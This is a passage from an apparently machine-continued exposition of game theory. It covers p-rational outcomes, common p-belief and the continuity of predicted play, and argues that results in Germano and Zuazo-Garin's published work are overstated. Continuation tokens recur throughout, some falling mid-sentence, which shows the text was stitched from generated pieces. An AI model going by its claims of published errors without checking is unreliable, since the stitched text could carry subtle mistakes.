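When row plays T, she faces L with probability 0.81/0.90 = 0.9, which is high enough to make T her best reply. Column always prefers L. The incentive constraints therefore hold. Whichever copy a player is playing, that player is exactly 90% sure that the other is rational, so the p-belief constraints hold too. This is a 0.9-rational outcome in which the players reach TL 81% of the time.

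### From confidence to frequency

At p = 0.9, TL is at least this likely. The proof has three steps and works for any finite game whose threshold is below p.

The first step is to show that a rational player always chooses a surviving strategy. Her strategy is a best reply to a belief that gives probability at least p to her opponents being rational too. By the same argument as for common p-belief, she chooses only p-rationalizable strategies, and when p is above the threshold, these are the surviving strategies. In the two-round game, a rational row player plays T and a rational column player plays L.

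Next, each player is rational with probability at least p. In every cell, row is at least p sure that column is rational. Under a common prior, her average confidence equals the actual probability that he is rational, so that probability is also at least p. The same argument applies to column's confidence in row. With more players, the argument can use any one player's confidence in all the others.

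Finally, everyone is rational together with probability at least p². A player knows her own choice and beliefs, so if she is rational in one state of a cell, she is rational in all of them. The states in which she is rational therefore consist of whole cells, and in each one she is at least p sure that her opponents are rational. This gives

P(all rational) = P(she is rational) × P(her opponents are rational, given that she is) ≥ p × p.

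Rational players choose surviving strategies, so with probability at least p², every player chooses a surviving strategy. The 2015 working paper by Germano and Zuazo-Garin adds that rationality is common p-belief with probability at least p². Whenever everyone is rational, each player assigns probability at least p to everyone being rational, so that event is p-evident.

If the two players have different levels of confidence, the same steps show that the probability that both are rational is at least the product of the two levels. For example, if the row player is always at least 95% sure that the column player is rational, and the column player is always at least 80% sure that the row player is rational, then both are rational at least 76% of the time.

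The probability that both players choose surviving strategies is at least 0.81 at p = 0.9, about 0.90 at p = 0.95 and about 0.98 at p = 0.99. For an analyst to be 95% sure of this outcome, each player must be about 97.5% sure that the other is rational. The prediction can be unreliable even when p is above the threshold. The two-round game has a threshold of about 0.635, and just above it the guaranteed probability of TL is only about 0.40. Even that guarantee disappears at p = 0.6, because row can then be rational and play B in every state.

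Actual play may be closer to the prediction than p² suggests, because irrational players sometimes choose surviving strategies by chance. Suppose each player in the two-round game is independently irrational one time in ten, and chooses by coin toss when irrational. Row then plays T 95% of the time and column plays L 95% of the time, so they reach TL about 90% of the time.

### Why the guarantee is p² and not p

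The published article by Germano and Zuazo-Garin has a stronger bound. Its Proposition 1 holds that when p is close enough to 1, all players together choose surviving strategies with probability at least p. This is too strong, and one of the article's own examples is enough to refute it:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

T strictly dominates B, and L strictly dominates R. Rational players therefore choose TL whatever they believe, and playing B or R is always a mistake. Because the dominated strategies have no place among the rational copies, only the p-belief constraints matter. Writing TL for the probability of that outcome, and likewise for the others, the article reduces them to four:

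- TL ≥ p(TL + TR)
- BL ≥ p(BL + BR)
- TL ≥ p(TL + BL)
- TR ≥ p(TR + BR)

If p is 0.8 and each player independently makes a mistake one time in five, TL has probability 0.64, TR and BL have 0.16 each, and BR has 0.04. Both sides of the constraint for T equal 0.64 (the right side is 0.8 × 0.80), and both sides of the constraint for B equal 0.16. Column's constraints hold in the same way. This is therefore a 0.8-rational outcome, but the players reach the surviving combination, TL, only 64% of the time.

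The proposition also fails at every higher level of confidence short of p = 1. If each player independently makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, all four constraints hold, but TL has probability p², which is less than p whenever 0 < p < 1.

The probability of TL cannot be below p² either. Adding column's two constraints shows that row plays T with probability at least p. By row's constraint for T, the probability of TL is at least p times the probability of T, so p² is the exact minimum in this game.

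The error is in the first step of the article's proof, which puts the probability that at least one player chooses a strictly dominated strategy at no more than 1 − p. That bound holds only for each player separately. In the example, row and column each make a mistake 20% of the time, but at least one of them does so 36% of the time. Lemma 1 of the same article proves that everyone is rational with probability at least p², which is the correct bound for the proposition.

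The 2012 abstract describes play as falling on surviving strategies "with high probability" and gives no number. That description is correct, since p² approaches 1 as p approaches 1. The bound of p already appears in the 2015 working paper, and the journal's page for the article lists no correction.

It may seem that some other pattern of mistakes would make TL even less likely. The next table keeps each player's mistakes at one in five and changes only how they coincide:

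| Mistakes | TL | TR | BL | BR | Row's confidence in column when she plays T | Her confidence when she plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never at the same time | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always at the same time | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |

When both players make as many mistakes as the definition allows, only independent mistakes satisfy it. If the mistakes never coincide, the probability of TL falls to 0.60, but row, when she is rational, is then only 75% sure that column is rational, and the definition requires at least 80%. If the mistakes always coincide, TL has the probability of 0.8 stated in Proposition 1, but row then knows whenever she plays B that column is making a mistake too, and the definition requires her to be at least 80% sure that he is rational even then.

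The bound p² is exact in many other two-player games. Suppose elimination removes at least one strategy of each player, and p is above the threshold but below 1. Suppose also that each player independently has probability 1 − p of being committed to one of her eliminated strategies, and that uncommitted players play a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. An uncommitted player is rational and is p sure that her opponent is uncommitted, so she chooses a surviving strategy. Both players choose surviving strategies exactly when both are uncommitted, which has probability p². If elimination removes strategies of only one player, only her mistakes can lead to an eliminated strategy being played, and the published bound of p is correct.

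### More than two players

Germano and Zuazo-Garin's lower bound of p² holds for any number of players, because p measures a player's confidence that all her opponents are rational. With three or more players, their assumptions imply a higher lower bound, because even an irrational player must assign probability at least p to everyone else being rational, which limits how often several players can be irrational at once.

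Let n be the number of players, q the probability that all of them are rational, and u the probability that the most reliable player is irrational. When this player is rational, she is at least p sure of the others, so

q ≥ p(1 − u).

Each of the other n − 1 players is irrational with probability at least u, and is the only irrational player in at least a share p of those cases. These cases don't overlap with one another, or with those in which the most reliable player is irrational. The probability that someone is irrational is therefore at least the sum of all of them:

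1 − q ≥ u + (n − 1)pu.

Combining the two inequalities gives

q ≥ (n − 1)p² / (1 + (n − 2)p).

If each of two players assigns probability p to the other being rational, the minimum probability that both are rational is p². With three players who each assign probability p = 0.8 to both opponents being rational, the minimum probability that all three are rational is about 0.71, compared with 0.64 for two players. A prior with 45 equally likely states reaches this minimum. All three players are rational in 32 states, each player is the only irrational one in 4, and all three are irrational in the remaining state. Each player is therefore rational in 40 states, and her opponents are both rational in 32 of them. She is irrational in the other 5, and her opponents are both rational in 4 of those. Whether or not she is rational, she assigns probability 0.8 to both opponents being rational.

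As the number of players grows, the minimum rises towards p, so the published bound is nearly right for large groups. But a high p is harder to reach in a large group. In the earlier example, a player who faced ten people, each independently rational with probability 0.95, could be only about 60% sure that all ten were rational. If she is as reliable as they are, the p² bound puts the probability that all eleven are rational at no less than about 36%, and the sharper formula raises this minimum to about 56%. The actual probability is about 57%.

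## Does predicted behaviour change smoothly as confidence falls?

Predicted behaviour can change abruptly as confidence falls. In the two-round game, the players reach TL at least 81% of the time when p is 0.9 and at least 64% of the time when p is 0.8, but at the game's threshold the guaranteed probability of TL drops from about 40% to zero. Germano and Zuazo-Garin's Theorem 2 is mostly correct, but this drop contradicts its claim that the set of p-rational outcomes varies continuously at every level of p.

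### Two ways for a set to jump

Each level of p allows many distributions of play, so we must define smooth change for the whole set of them. Mathematicians say that such a set varies continuously at p if it meets two conditions.

Upper hemicontinuity at p rules out sudden additions to the set of possible outcomes. If confidence moves slightly away from p, every outcome possible at the new level must be close to one possible at p. Lower hemicontinuity rules out sudden losses, so every outcome possible at p must be close to an outcome possible at each nearby level.

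A set that varies with p can be upper hemicontinuous without being lower hemicontinuous, or the reverse. Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 1 when p is at most 0.6, but must be 0 when p is higher. Upper hemicontinuity holds at p = 0.6 because a small change in p adds no values of x. Lower hemicontinuity fails there because a small increase in p removes x = 1 and every value near it. If x also had to be 0 at exactly p = 0.6, lower hemicontinuity would hold there because a small change in p would still allow x = 0. Upper hemicontinuity would fail because a small decrease in p would allow x = 1.

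### The parts of the theorem that hold

Theorem 2 describes how the set of p-rational outcomes grows from the correlated equilibria at p = 1 to all distributions of play at p = 0. The set is convex, so any average of two p-rational outcomes is also p-rational. For example, the players could all watch the same coin toss and play according to one outcome after heads and the other after tails. The set is also compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary, so there is always a lowest probability that TL can have.

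The theorem also shows that at any p below 1, the set of p-rational outcomes has the same dimension as the set of all distributions. A game with four combinations of strategies has a three-dimensional set of distributions, because any three of the probabilities determine the fourth. In the two-round game, the only correlated equilibrium is the point where TL has probability 1. At p = 0.99, the p-rational outcomes already form a small solid around that point, so some probability can move from TL to any mix of the other three combinations.

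The published proof uses the fact that some p-rational outcomes give every strategy positive probability. That isn't quite enough, since a set containing only one distribution could also meet this condition, but the claim is true. Suppose each player has a small, independent chance of being committed to a strategy drawn at random, and the uncommitted players play a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. If commitment is rare enough, everyone is more than p sure of the others' rationality. We can then shift a little probability among the cases in which all the players are committed. No uncommitted player is present in those cases, so the uncommitted players' best replies stay the same, and a small enough shift leaves the committed players more than p sure that the others are rational. Those cases include every combination of strategies, so such shifts can move the distribution of play in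 any direction.

The set of p-rational outcomes is upper hemicontinuous at every p. This means that if outcomes that are possible at confidence levels approaching p converge to a distribution, that distribution is possible at p. It holds because the conditions that define p-rational outcomes in the doubled game are all weak inequalities, and a weak inequality that holds along a sequence also holds in the limit.

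The set also cannot jump as p rises towards a given level. A player who is at least 90% sure is also at least 80% sure, so every outcome that is possible at one level of confidence is also possible at all lower levels. Together with upper hemicontinuity, this makes the set continuous from below.

At p = 1 there are no higher confidence levels to check, so the set of p-rational outcomes is fully continuous there. When players are confident enough, every p-rational outcome is close to some correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is itself a p-rational outcome. Germano and Zuazo-Garin's conclusion about the robustness of correlated equilibrium depends on this case, so it still holds. The set could still jump only at some p below 1, when confidence rises slightly above that level.

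### Games without a jump

Some games have no jump. In the game from the previous section where T and L are strictly dominant, the lowest possible probability of TL is p², which falls gradually from 1 to 0 as p does, because rational players have no reason to change their behaviour when they doubt each other's rationality.

Predicted behaviour also changes smoothly in matching pennies, Germano and Zuazo-Garin's second example. Row wins 1 if both players choose the same side of a coin, and column wins 1 otherwise. The only correlated equilibrium gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4, so row wins half the time. Germano and Zuazo-Garin note in the working paper that average payoffs can move away from this value when p is below 1. Row's probability of winning can then be anywhere from p/2 to 1 − p/2. Row is rational with probability at least p, and when she is rational she wins at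 least half the time, because one side of the coin always gives her an even chance or better. She therefore wins with probability at least p/2. By the same argument, column also wins with probability at least p/2, so row wins with probability at most 1 − p/2.

Row's chance of winning can reach either limit. To see how it reaches the lower one, suppose column is always rational, while row is irrational with probability 1 − p and always loses when she is irrational. Row then wins half of the remaining games, or p/2 of all games. Her chance of winning is between 47.5% and 52.5% at p = 0.95, and between 40% and 60% at p = 0.8. The range widens steadily as p falls, until it runs from 0% to 100% at p = 0.

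### The jump in the two-round game

The threshold in the two-round game is 47/74 (about 0.635), the probability of L at which T and B are equally good for row.

Set p at exactly 47/74 and consider this distribution:

| | L, rational copy | R, irrational copy |
|---|---|---|
| B, rational copy | 47/74 | 27/74 |

Row always plays B. Her average payoff is about 62.96, and T would give her the same, so B is a best reply and she is rational. She is 47/74 sure that column is rational, exactly as the definition requires. Column is certain that row is rational, both when he plays L and when he mistakenly plays R. The distribution meets every condition for a p-rational outcome, and the players never reach TL.

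If p rises even slightly, T becomes the only best reply for a rational row player, and by the p² bound TL has probability above 0.403 in every p-rational outcome. None of these outcomes is close to the one in the table. Lower hemicontinuity therefore fails at the threshold, so the continuity claimed in Theorem 2 fails too.

The lowest possible probabilities at different levels of confidence are:

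| Confidence p | Column plays L | Row plays T | They reach TL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Just above 47/74 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.403 |
| Exactly 47/74 | 0.635 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The entries below the threshold follow from the one at the threshold, because any outcome possible at 47/74 is also possible at lower confidence levels. Only the prediction for row jumps. Column plays L whenever he is rational, which has probability at least p, so the minimum probability of L falls steadily as p falls. Row plays T only while she is confident enough that column is rational, and without that confidence she can abandon T entirely and still be rational.

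The behaviour of a particular pair can jump in the same way. Suppose row is always rational, column plays R by mistake with probability 1 − p, and row knows this. When p is slightly above 47/74, row always plays T, and they reach TL about 63.5% of the time. If p falls slightly below 47/74, she switches to always playing B, so they never reach TL. The switch hardly changes her average payoff, because T and B are nearly tied for her at that point, but it raises column's average payoff from about 42 to about 76.

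In a large population the change may look gradual even if every pair behaves like this, because the row players don't all switch at the same time. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8 across pairs. Row then plays T in about 55% of pairs. If p falls by one percentage point in every pair, that share drops to about 52%.

### Where the published proof goes wrong

To prove lower hemicontinuity, Germano and Zuazo-Garin start with a distribution over the doubled game that satisfies all the constraints at p, and take a sequence of confidence levels that approaches p. If the distribution violates the constraints at one of these levels, they replace it with the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraints at that level. They then need to show that these replacements approach the original distribution.

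The article argues that they do because only the p-belief constraints depend on p. These constraints are linear in p, and they define nonempty, convex and compact sets. But these properties are not enough. The earlier example of a number x that must be 0 when p is above 0.6 has all of them, since we can write its rule as

(p − 0.6)x ≤ 0, with x between 0 and 1.

This inequality is linear in p, and at every p the permitted values of x form a nonempty, convex and compact set. At p = 0.6, x = 1 is permitted, but at any higher p the permitted value nearest to 1 is 0.

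The two-round game contains the same inequality. Let m be the probability that row is rational and plays B. In these cases column must be rational with probability at least p, and a rational column player chooses L, so the probability of L is at least pm. But B is a best reply only if the probability of L is at most (47/74)m. The two conditions together give

(p − 47/74)m ≤ 0.

The largest possible value of m is 1 for p up to the threshold and 0 above it. The proof overlooks that a replacement must satisfy the incentive constraints as well as the p-belief constraints. When p rises slightly above 47/74, a slightly higher probability of L would give row the confidence she needs, but B would then no longer be her best reply. The nearest distribution that satisfies both conditions puts no probability on the rational copy of B.

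Relabelling row's choice of B as irrational does not help. She always plays B in the outcome without TL, so column would be certain that she is irrational, but the definition requires him to be at least p sure that she is rational.

### How much continuity remains

The proof can be repaired to show that jumps occur at only finitely many levels of confidence. Take a distribution over the doubled game that satisfies the constraints at some p below 1. Suppose every strategy copy it uses can also have positive probability at some higher level of confidence. Averages of permitted distributions are permitted, so a single distribution at some level q above p uses all of these copies.

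We now mix a small share of this second distribution, say 1%, into the first. The incentive constraints still hold, because they hold for both distributions and are linear in the probabilities. For each copy, the player's confidence in her opponents is now an average of a number at least p and a number at least q, with positive weight on both, so it is strictly above p. The mixture therefore satisfies the constraints at levels slightly above p, and we can bring it as close as we like to the original by reducing the share. This means there are outcomes close to the original at slightly higher levels of confidence, as lower hemicontinuity requires.

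The argument fails only if the distribution uses a copy that cannot have positive probability at any higher level. Irrational copies never cause this problem below p = 1, since a player can always have a small chance of making any given mistake. The copy must therefore represent a rational player's choice of a strategy, and p must be the highest level at which she might choose it. Each strategy has at most one such level, so there can be no more jumps than there are strategies in the game.

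In the two-round game, only strategy B causes a jump. Rational players can choose T and L at every level of confidence, and column can never rationally choose R. The set of p-rational outcomes is therefore continuous everywhere except at 47/74. In matching pennies, rational players can choose either side of the coin at every level, so there is no jump.

### The size and number of jumps

The drop is larger in games with a higher threshold. In the three-round game, the guaranteed probability of BR is about 0.65 just above the threshold of 67/83. At the threshold, column may always play L because row mistakenly plays T with probability 16/83, and row may reply with M whenever she is rational. Both players then have the required confidence but never play BR, so its guaranteed probability falls to zero.

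In the two-round game, the guarantee for TL drops from about 0.94 to zero when row's payoff at BR is 890, and from about 0.99 to zero when it is 8,900. The set of p-rational outcomes is continuous at p = 1 in all of these games, but an analyst can't infer from this how far below 1 the prediction holds. When row's payoff at BR is 8,900, players who are 99.5% sure of each other may never reach TL.

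A game can also have more than one jump. In the version of the three-round game where column gets 40 at TL instead of 86, L and M return at different levels of confidence. The lowest possible probabilities are:

| Confidence p | Column plays R | Row plays B | They reach BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.638 | p | p | p² |
| Above 0.568, up to 0.638 | p | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 0.568 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As confidence falls, the guarantee for row's choice disappears before the guarantee for column's. An analyst whose estimate of p lies between the two jumps can still say something about column's choice, but can no longer predict how often the pair will reach BR.

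### A more cautious result from 2020

Germano and colleagues make a weaker claim about the list of p-rationalizable strategies. In Proposition 3, they state that the list is upper hemicontinuous at every level of confidence, but they claim full continuity only at p = 1, when players are certain of each other's rationality. They prove lower hemicontinuity at p = 1 using the fact that reducing confidence can add strategies but never remove them. The same reasoning makes the set of p-rational outcomes continuous at p = 1.

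In the two-round game, the distribution of play can jump along with the list of strategies. Just above the threshold, row plays B at most 36.5% of the time, and only by mistake. At the threshold, B returns to the list of strategies she might rationally choose, and she may then play it every time. A jump in the list does not by itself imply a jump in play, because a strategy could in principle return to the list with a probability that starts near zero and grows.

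The 2020 paper does not correct Theorem 2 of the earlier article. One of its footnotes repeats the claim that p-rational outcomes are continuous for every p up to 1, and the journal's page for the earlier article shows no correction to the theorem.

Germano and Zuazo-Garin also use the theorem to define a measure of rationality, the largest p at which an observed distribution of play is a p-rational outcome. The error does not affect this use, because the largest p exists even though the set of p-rational outcomes can jump. A distribution that is possible at one level of confidence is possible at all lower levels, and upper hemicontinuity ensures that there is a highest level at which it is possible.

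Because of the jump, however, a small error in an analyst's estimate of p can cause a large error in predicted behaviour. Suppose the estimate for the two-round game is 0.64, which implies that the players reach TL at least 41% of the time. Upper hemicontinuity ensures that this remains nearly correct if the true p is close enough to 0.64, which here means within less than half a percentage point. If the true value is 0.63, the players may never reach TL. An estimate of 0.9 can be off by much more, because the players still reach TL at least 64% of the time if the true value is 0.8.

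## Which assumptions about beliefs does the guarantee need?

In a two-player game, if p is above the game's threshold, the probability that both players choose strategies that survive elimination is at least p². This guarantee assumes that all players share the same prior and that in every state each player, rational or not, assigns probability at least p to her opponents being rational. Seemingly minor changes to these assumptions can rule out irrational play or leave behaviour unrestricted.

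### Belief about opponents and belief about everyone

The assumption covers the rationality of a player's opponents but not her own. Germano and Zuazo-Garin do not require that everyone's rationality be common p-belief in every state, because that would rule out all irrational play, even if p were only 0.01. An irrational player knows she is irrational, so she gives probability zero to everyone being rational.

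With a common prior, the players in the two-round game would then always reach TL, whether p was 0.01 or 0.99. This is consistent with the three-round game, where players whose rationality was common 0.8-belief ended up at ML, because common p-belief did not hold in every state of that example. Column thought row might mistakenly play T, so the model must include a state in which she does, and common p-belief fails in that state. Common p-belief can hold in one state while players make mistakes in others, but if it holds in every state, there is no state in which a player makes a mistake. As Germano and Zuazo-Garin explain in the working paper, the players in these models all know the full list of states, so whatever is true in every state is common knowledge.

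Assuming only that players are confident in their opponents' rationality still allows the players themselves to make mistakes. In the 0.9-rational outcome described earlier, row plays B by mistake 10% of the time. When she does, she is still 90% sure that column is rational, but she gives probability zero to everyone being rational, since that includes her.

Dov Samet suggested a different condition to Germano and Zuazo-Garin, which requires common p-belief in everyone's rationality only with probability at least 1 − ε under the common prior. Wherever that common p-belief holds, players choose p-rationalizable strategies. If p is above the threshold, these strategies all survive elimination, so all players choose surviving strategies with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever they believe the rest of the time. The 0.9-rational outcome meets Samet's condition with ε = 0.19. Germano and Zuazo-Garin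 kept their own definition because Samet's is harder to compute with.

### Without a common prior

Suppose the players in the two-round game have different priors. Row plays B out of habit 99% of the time, and column plays R out of habit 99% of the time. Each knows their own habit, but row is always 90% sure that column will play L, and column is always 90% sure that row will play T.

Row is rational whenever she plays T, because T is her best reply to her belief, and column is rational whenever he plays L. Each is therefore always 90% sure that the other is rational. But if their choices are independent, they play BR about 98% of the time and TL once in ten thousand games.

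Germano and Zuazo-Garin state that, without a common prior, mutual p-belief allows any behaviour, even at p = 1. The p = 1 case requires a change to the published model, in which every player's prior gives every state positive probability. With such priors, a player who is certain of something cannot be wrong, so if every player is certain in every state that the others are rational, everyone is rational. The claim holds if players may give probability zero to states that occur. Row can then be certain that column plays L, and column certain that row plays T, while row actually plays B and column plays R.

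Part of the proof of the p² bound holds without a common prior. Above the threshold, a rational player still chooses a surviving strategy, because that step uses only the players' beliefs. The next step fails because row's average confidence that column is rational equals the probability her own prior assigns to it, which may be far from how often he is rational.

Hu showed that players choose p-rationalizable strategies wherever everyone's rationality is common p-belief. This result does not need a common prior. It also does not need the players to understand each other any better, since the condition can hold only where they are rational. The result does not show how often that is the case.

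An analyst can replace the common prior with direct evidence of how often players make mistakes. Suppose each of two players is rational at least 90% of the time and, when rational, has confidence above the threshold that the other is rational. Each makes a mistake at most 10% of the time, so both choose surviving strategies at least 80% of the time. This is slightly below the 81% that a common prior guarantees at p = 0.9, because the two players may never make mistakes at the same time.

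A common prior also rules out some behaviour that involves no irrationality. The working paper gives this coordination game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the players always end up at BL, where both get nothing. Like Ann and Bob at up-right, both may be rational but wrong about what the other will do. With a common prior, however, players who always play BL must expect it, so both are irrational not to switch. Always playing BL is then not a p-rational outcome for any positive p. An analyst who assumes a common prior must therefore blame irrationality for what may be a misunderstanding. Dekel and Gul are dissatisfied with epistemic arguments for Nash equilibrium partly because of their concerns about the common prior.

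### What irrational players believe

It is a strong assumption that even an irrational player is at least p sure that her opponents are rational. Germano and Zuazo-Garin therefore also consider a version in which rational players are at least p sure that their opponents are rational, and irrational players are at least q sure. If q is zero, irrational players may believe anything.

If the players always choose BR in the game where T and L are strictly dominant, both are always irrational, and both know it. The requirement on rational players is met even at p = 1, because there are no rational players to violate it. The only correlated equilibrium of this game is TL, so outcomes need not approach correlated equilibrium as rational players become certain that their opponents are rational. At p = 1 and q = 0, any mix of TL and BR is possible. In such a mix, a rational player is certain that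 her opponent is rational, and an irrational player is certain that her opponent is irrational.

In the doubled game, Germano and Zuazo-Garin apply p to the rational copies and q to the irrational ones, but a player who uses an irrational copy may still be choosing well. With q = 0, row could play the irrational copy of T while knowing that column will play R. She is in fact rational, since T is dominant, so she should have to be p sure that column is rational. The test matches the definition only if players use irrational copies just for real mistakes.

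A small positive q restores much of the guarantee. With two players, let r be the probability that the more reliable one is rational, and x the probability that both are. When the more reliable player is rational, the other is too with probability at least p, so x ≥ pr. When she is irrational, the other is still rational with probability at least q. The other player is therefore rational with probability at least pr + q(1 − r), and this cannot exceed r. Rearranging gives r ≥ q/(1 − p + q), and so

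x ≥ pq/(1 − p + q).

When q equals p, this is the familiar p². Above the threshold, it is also a lower bound on the probability that both players choose surviving strategies:

| Irrational players' confidence q | Guarantee at p = 0.9 | Guarantee at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as p | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prior with twelve equally likely states reaches the minimum for p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. Both players are rational in nine states, only the first is irrational in one, only the second is irrational in another, and both are irrational in the last. Each player is therefore rational in ten of the twelve states. Germano and Zuazo-Garin's own calculation shows only that each is rational with probability at least q, which is one half here.

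The guarantee is strong when q is large compared with 1 − p. Germano and Zuazo-Garin note that outcomes approach correlated equilibrium if p and q both approach 1. With two players, p approaching 1 is enough if q stays at any fixed positive level, because the probability that anyone is irrational then falls to zero. The guarantee can be weak when mistakes have a shared cause. If both players misread the same confusing instructions, for example, row's mistakes will mostly occur when column is also making one, so q will be low.

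### Believing each statement and believing them all together

In state 3 of the six-state example, both players believed each statement in the chain separately, but the event {1, 2, 3} was not common 0.6-belief. Morris calls an event iterated p-belief when the players believe the statements in this way. Common p-belief implies iterated p-belief.

The same example can show which of the two matters for play. The six states are equally likely. Player 1 can tell apart {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, and Player 2 can tell apart {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. Each decides whether to invest in a joint project. Investing pays 2 if the other invests and loses 3 if not, while staying out pays nothing, so a player should invest only if she is at least 60% sure that the other will. Suppose Player 2 is always rational, but Player 1 is rational only in states 1, 2 and 3, and always stays out in the others. We can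 then eliminate investment wherever a player could not be confident enough:

| Step | States where Player 1 may invest | States where Player 2 may invest |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out when irrational | 1, 2, 3 | all |
| Player 2 takes this into account | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Player 1 responds | 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Player 2 responds | 3 | none |
| Player 1 responds | none | none |

Neither player ever invests, even in state 3, where both are rational and Player 1's rationality is iterated 0.6-belief. Morris proves a more general result for two-player coordination games of this kind, where some players have a dominant reason to stay out in certain states. Investment survives elimination only where a player is confident enough that there is common belief, at the required level, that no player has such a reason.

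Iterated p-belief matters for a different process, in which players adjust to each other over time. Suppose both players are now rational in every state. Player 1 starts by investing in states 1, 2 and 3, and Player 2 in states 1, 3 and 4. Each then repeatedly switches to the best reply to the other's previous strategy. Player 1 switches to investing in states 3 and 4, and after that neither changes, so in state 3 both invest throughout. Player 2 stays confident enough to keep investing because Player 1 is now free to invest in state 4. Morris shows that under this process both players invest throughout in exactly those states where both starting events are iterated p-belief at the required level. He does not find the process especially compelling, and chose it because it gives a precise connection to iterated p-belief.

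Elimination therefore depends on common p-belief, though in short games iterated p-belief is nearly as good. A player who believes each of K statements with probability p believes all of them with probability at least 1 − K(1 − p). In the three-round game, row plays B if she is more than 51/80 sure that column is both rational and trusting enough to play R. It is enough for her to believe each of these two things with probability above about 0.819, which is only slightly more than the game's threshold of 0.807. In longer games, the joint probability can fall further below the individual ones. For example, ten statements that each have probability 0.99 may have a probability of only 0.90 of all being true.

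For any p below 1 and any q above one half and no higher than p, Morris constructs an event that is iterated p-belief almost all the time but never common q-belief. When p is 0.999 and q is 0.501, the number of states in his construction has more than 13,000 digits. Far fewer states may be enough, since he can rule out such an event only in models with fewer than nine states.

For two players with a common prior, the problem disappears when the belief threshold is below one half. For instance, if p is at least 0.4 and an event fails to be iterated p-belief 1% of the time, it fails to be common 0.4-belief at most 3% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds in games with thresholds below 0.4, even if players hold each of their beliefs about each other's rationality separately.

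### Irrationality as a change of payoffs

So far we have treated some players as irrational. Germano and Zuazo-Garin show that we can describe the same behaviour with players who are all rational but whose payoffs may differ from those in the table. They adapt a method from *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995), which studies games whose payoffs are very likely, but not certain, to be the ones in the table.

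In this version, each player privately learns her type. A standard type has the payoffs of the original game. A committed type gets 1 for playing one particular strategy and 0 for playing any other, whatever the others do. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type chooses a best reply given her beliefs about the others' types and what each of those types does. Germano and Zuazo-Garin prove that a distribution of play is a p-rational outcome exactly when it can arise from such an equilibrium in which every type assigns probability at least p to all her opponents being standard. The proof turns each rational copy in the doubled game into a standard type and each irrational copy into a committed type.

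An analyst therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether someone has made a mistake or has unusual preferences. A column player who chooses R in the two-round game may have misread the table. Or he may expect row to play B and choose R out of generosity, because it gives her 89 instead of 48. Row doesn't need to know which explanation is right, only how likely he is to play R. For the guarantee to apply, she must be confident both that column reasons well and that the table describes what he wants, because someone who reasons perfectly but has other goals counts as irrational here.

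Kajii and Morris require less than this. They limit only the overall probability that payoffs differ from those in the table, so a standard type may sometimes be almost certain that she faces a committed type. Suppose that in the two-round game someone is committed 1% of the time, and that row can sometimes tell when column is likely to be committed to R. Row plays B only when she gives R a probability of at least 27/74. Since column plays R at most 1% of the time, row can have this much doubt at most 74/27 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the time. The players therefore reach TL at least about 97.3% of the time.

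In the three-round game, the same kind of doubt grows from round to round. If row is committed to T 1% of the time, column may have reason to play L about 5.2% of the time. Standard row players may then have reason to play M about 11.6% of the time. Adding the original 1%, the players may fail to reach BR in about 12.6% of games. Mutual p-belief prevents this growth by limiting each player's doubt in every state, including those in which she has received information that raises it.

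In any game where elimination leaves only one combination of strategies, players still choose that combination nearly all the time if the overall chance of different payoffs is small enough. This follows from Kajii and Morris's result that a Nash equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium. Being the only Nash equilibrium is not enough, as one of their examples shows. Three players each choose heads, tails or a safe option that always pays ¼. Each gains by choosing heads or tails only if a particular neighbour chooses the opposite side. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play safe, but elimination removes nothing, because heads is a best reply to tails and tails to heads. Even an arbitrarily small chance that a player has different payoffs can ensure that the three never all play safe.

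## Is being probably rational the same as being nearly optimal?

So far, an irrational player could do anything, however much payoff she lost. Another way to weaken rationality is to assume that players always give up at most a small amount ε of expected payoff. The two assumptions can lead to very different predictions. In the two-round game, column loses 24 by playing R if row plays T, and 12 if she plays B. If he is irrational one time in ten, he may play R one time in ten. If ε is 5, he never plays R, but if ε is 15 and he expects row to play B, he may play R every time.

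### Elimination with a margin

A strategy is an ε-best reply to a belief if no other strategy has an expected payoff more than ε higher. To find the ε-rationalizable strategies, we run ordinary elimination with this looser standard. In each round, a strategy stays if it is an ε-best reply to some belief that gives probability 1 to the opponents' remaining strategies. Players may therefore give up as much as ε in expected payoff, but they are certain that their opponents give up no more than ε. Germano and colleagues also allow ε to be negative, which means that a strategy must beat every alternative by at least |ε|.

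By the same minimax argument, a round removes a strategy exactly when some pure or mixed replacement gains more than ε against every combination of strategies the opponents have left. Any loss the replacement would suffer against eliminated strategies no longer matters, because players are certain that nobody will play them.

In the two-round game, if ε is below 12, the first round removes R and the second removes B, which is 27 worse than T against L. This leaves TL as the only prediction. At ε = 12, R stays because the column player may expect B, and B stays because it is the row player's best reply to R. In the three-round game, BR is the only prediction for any ε below 16.

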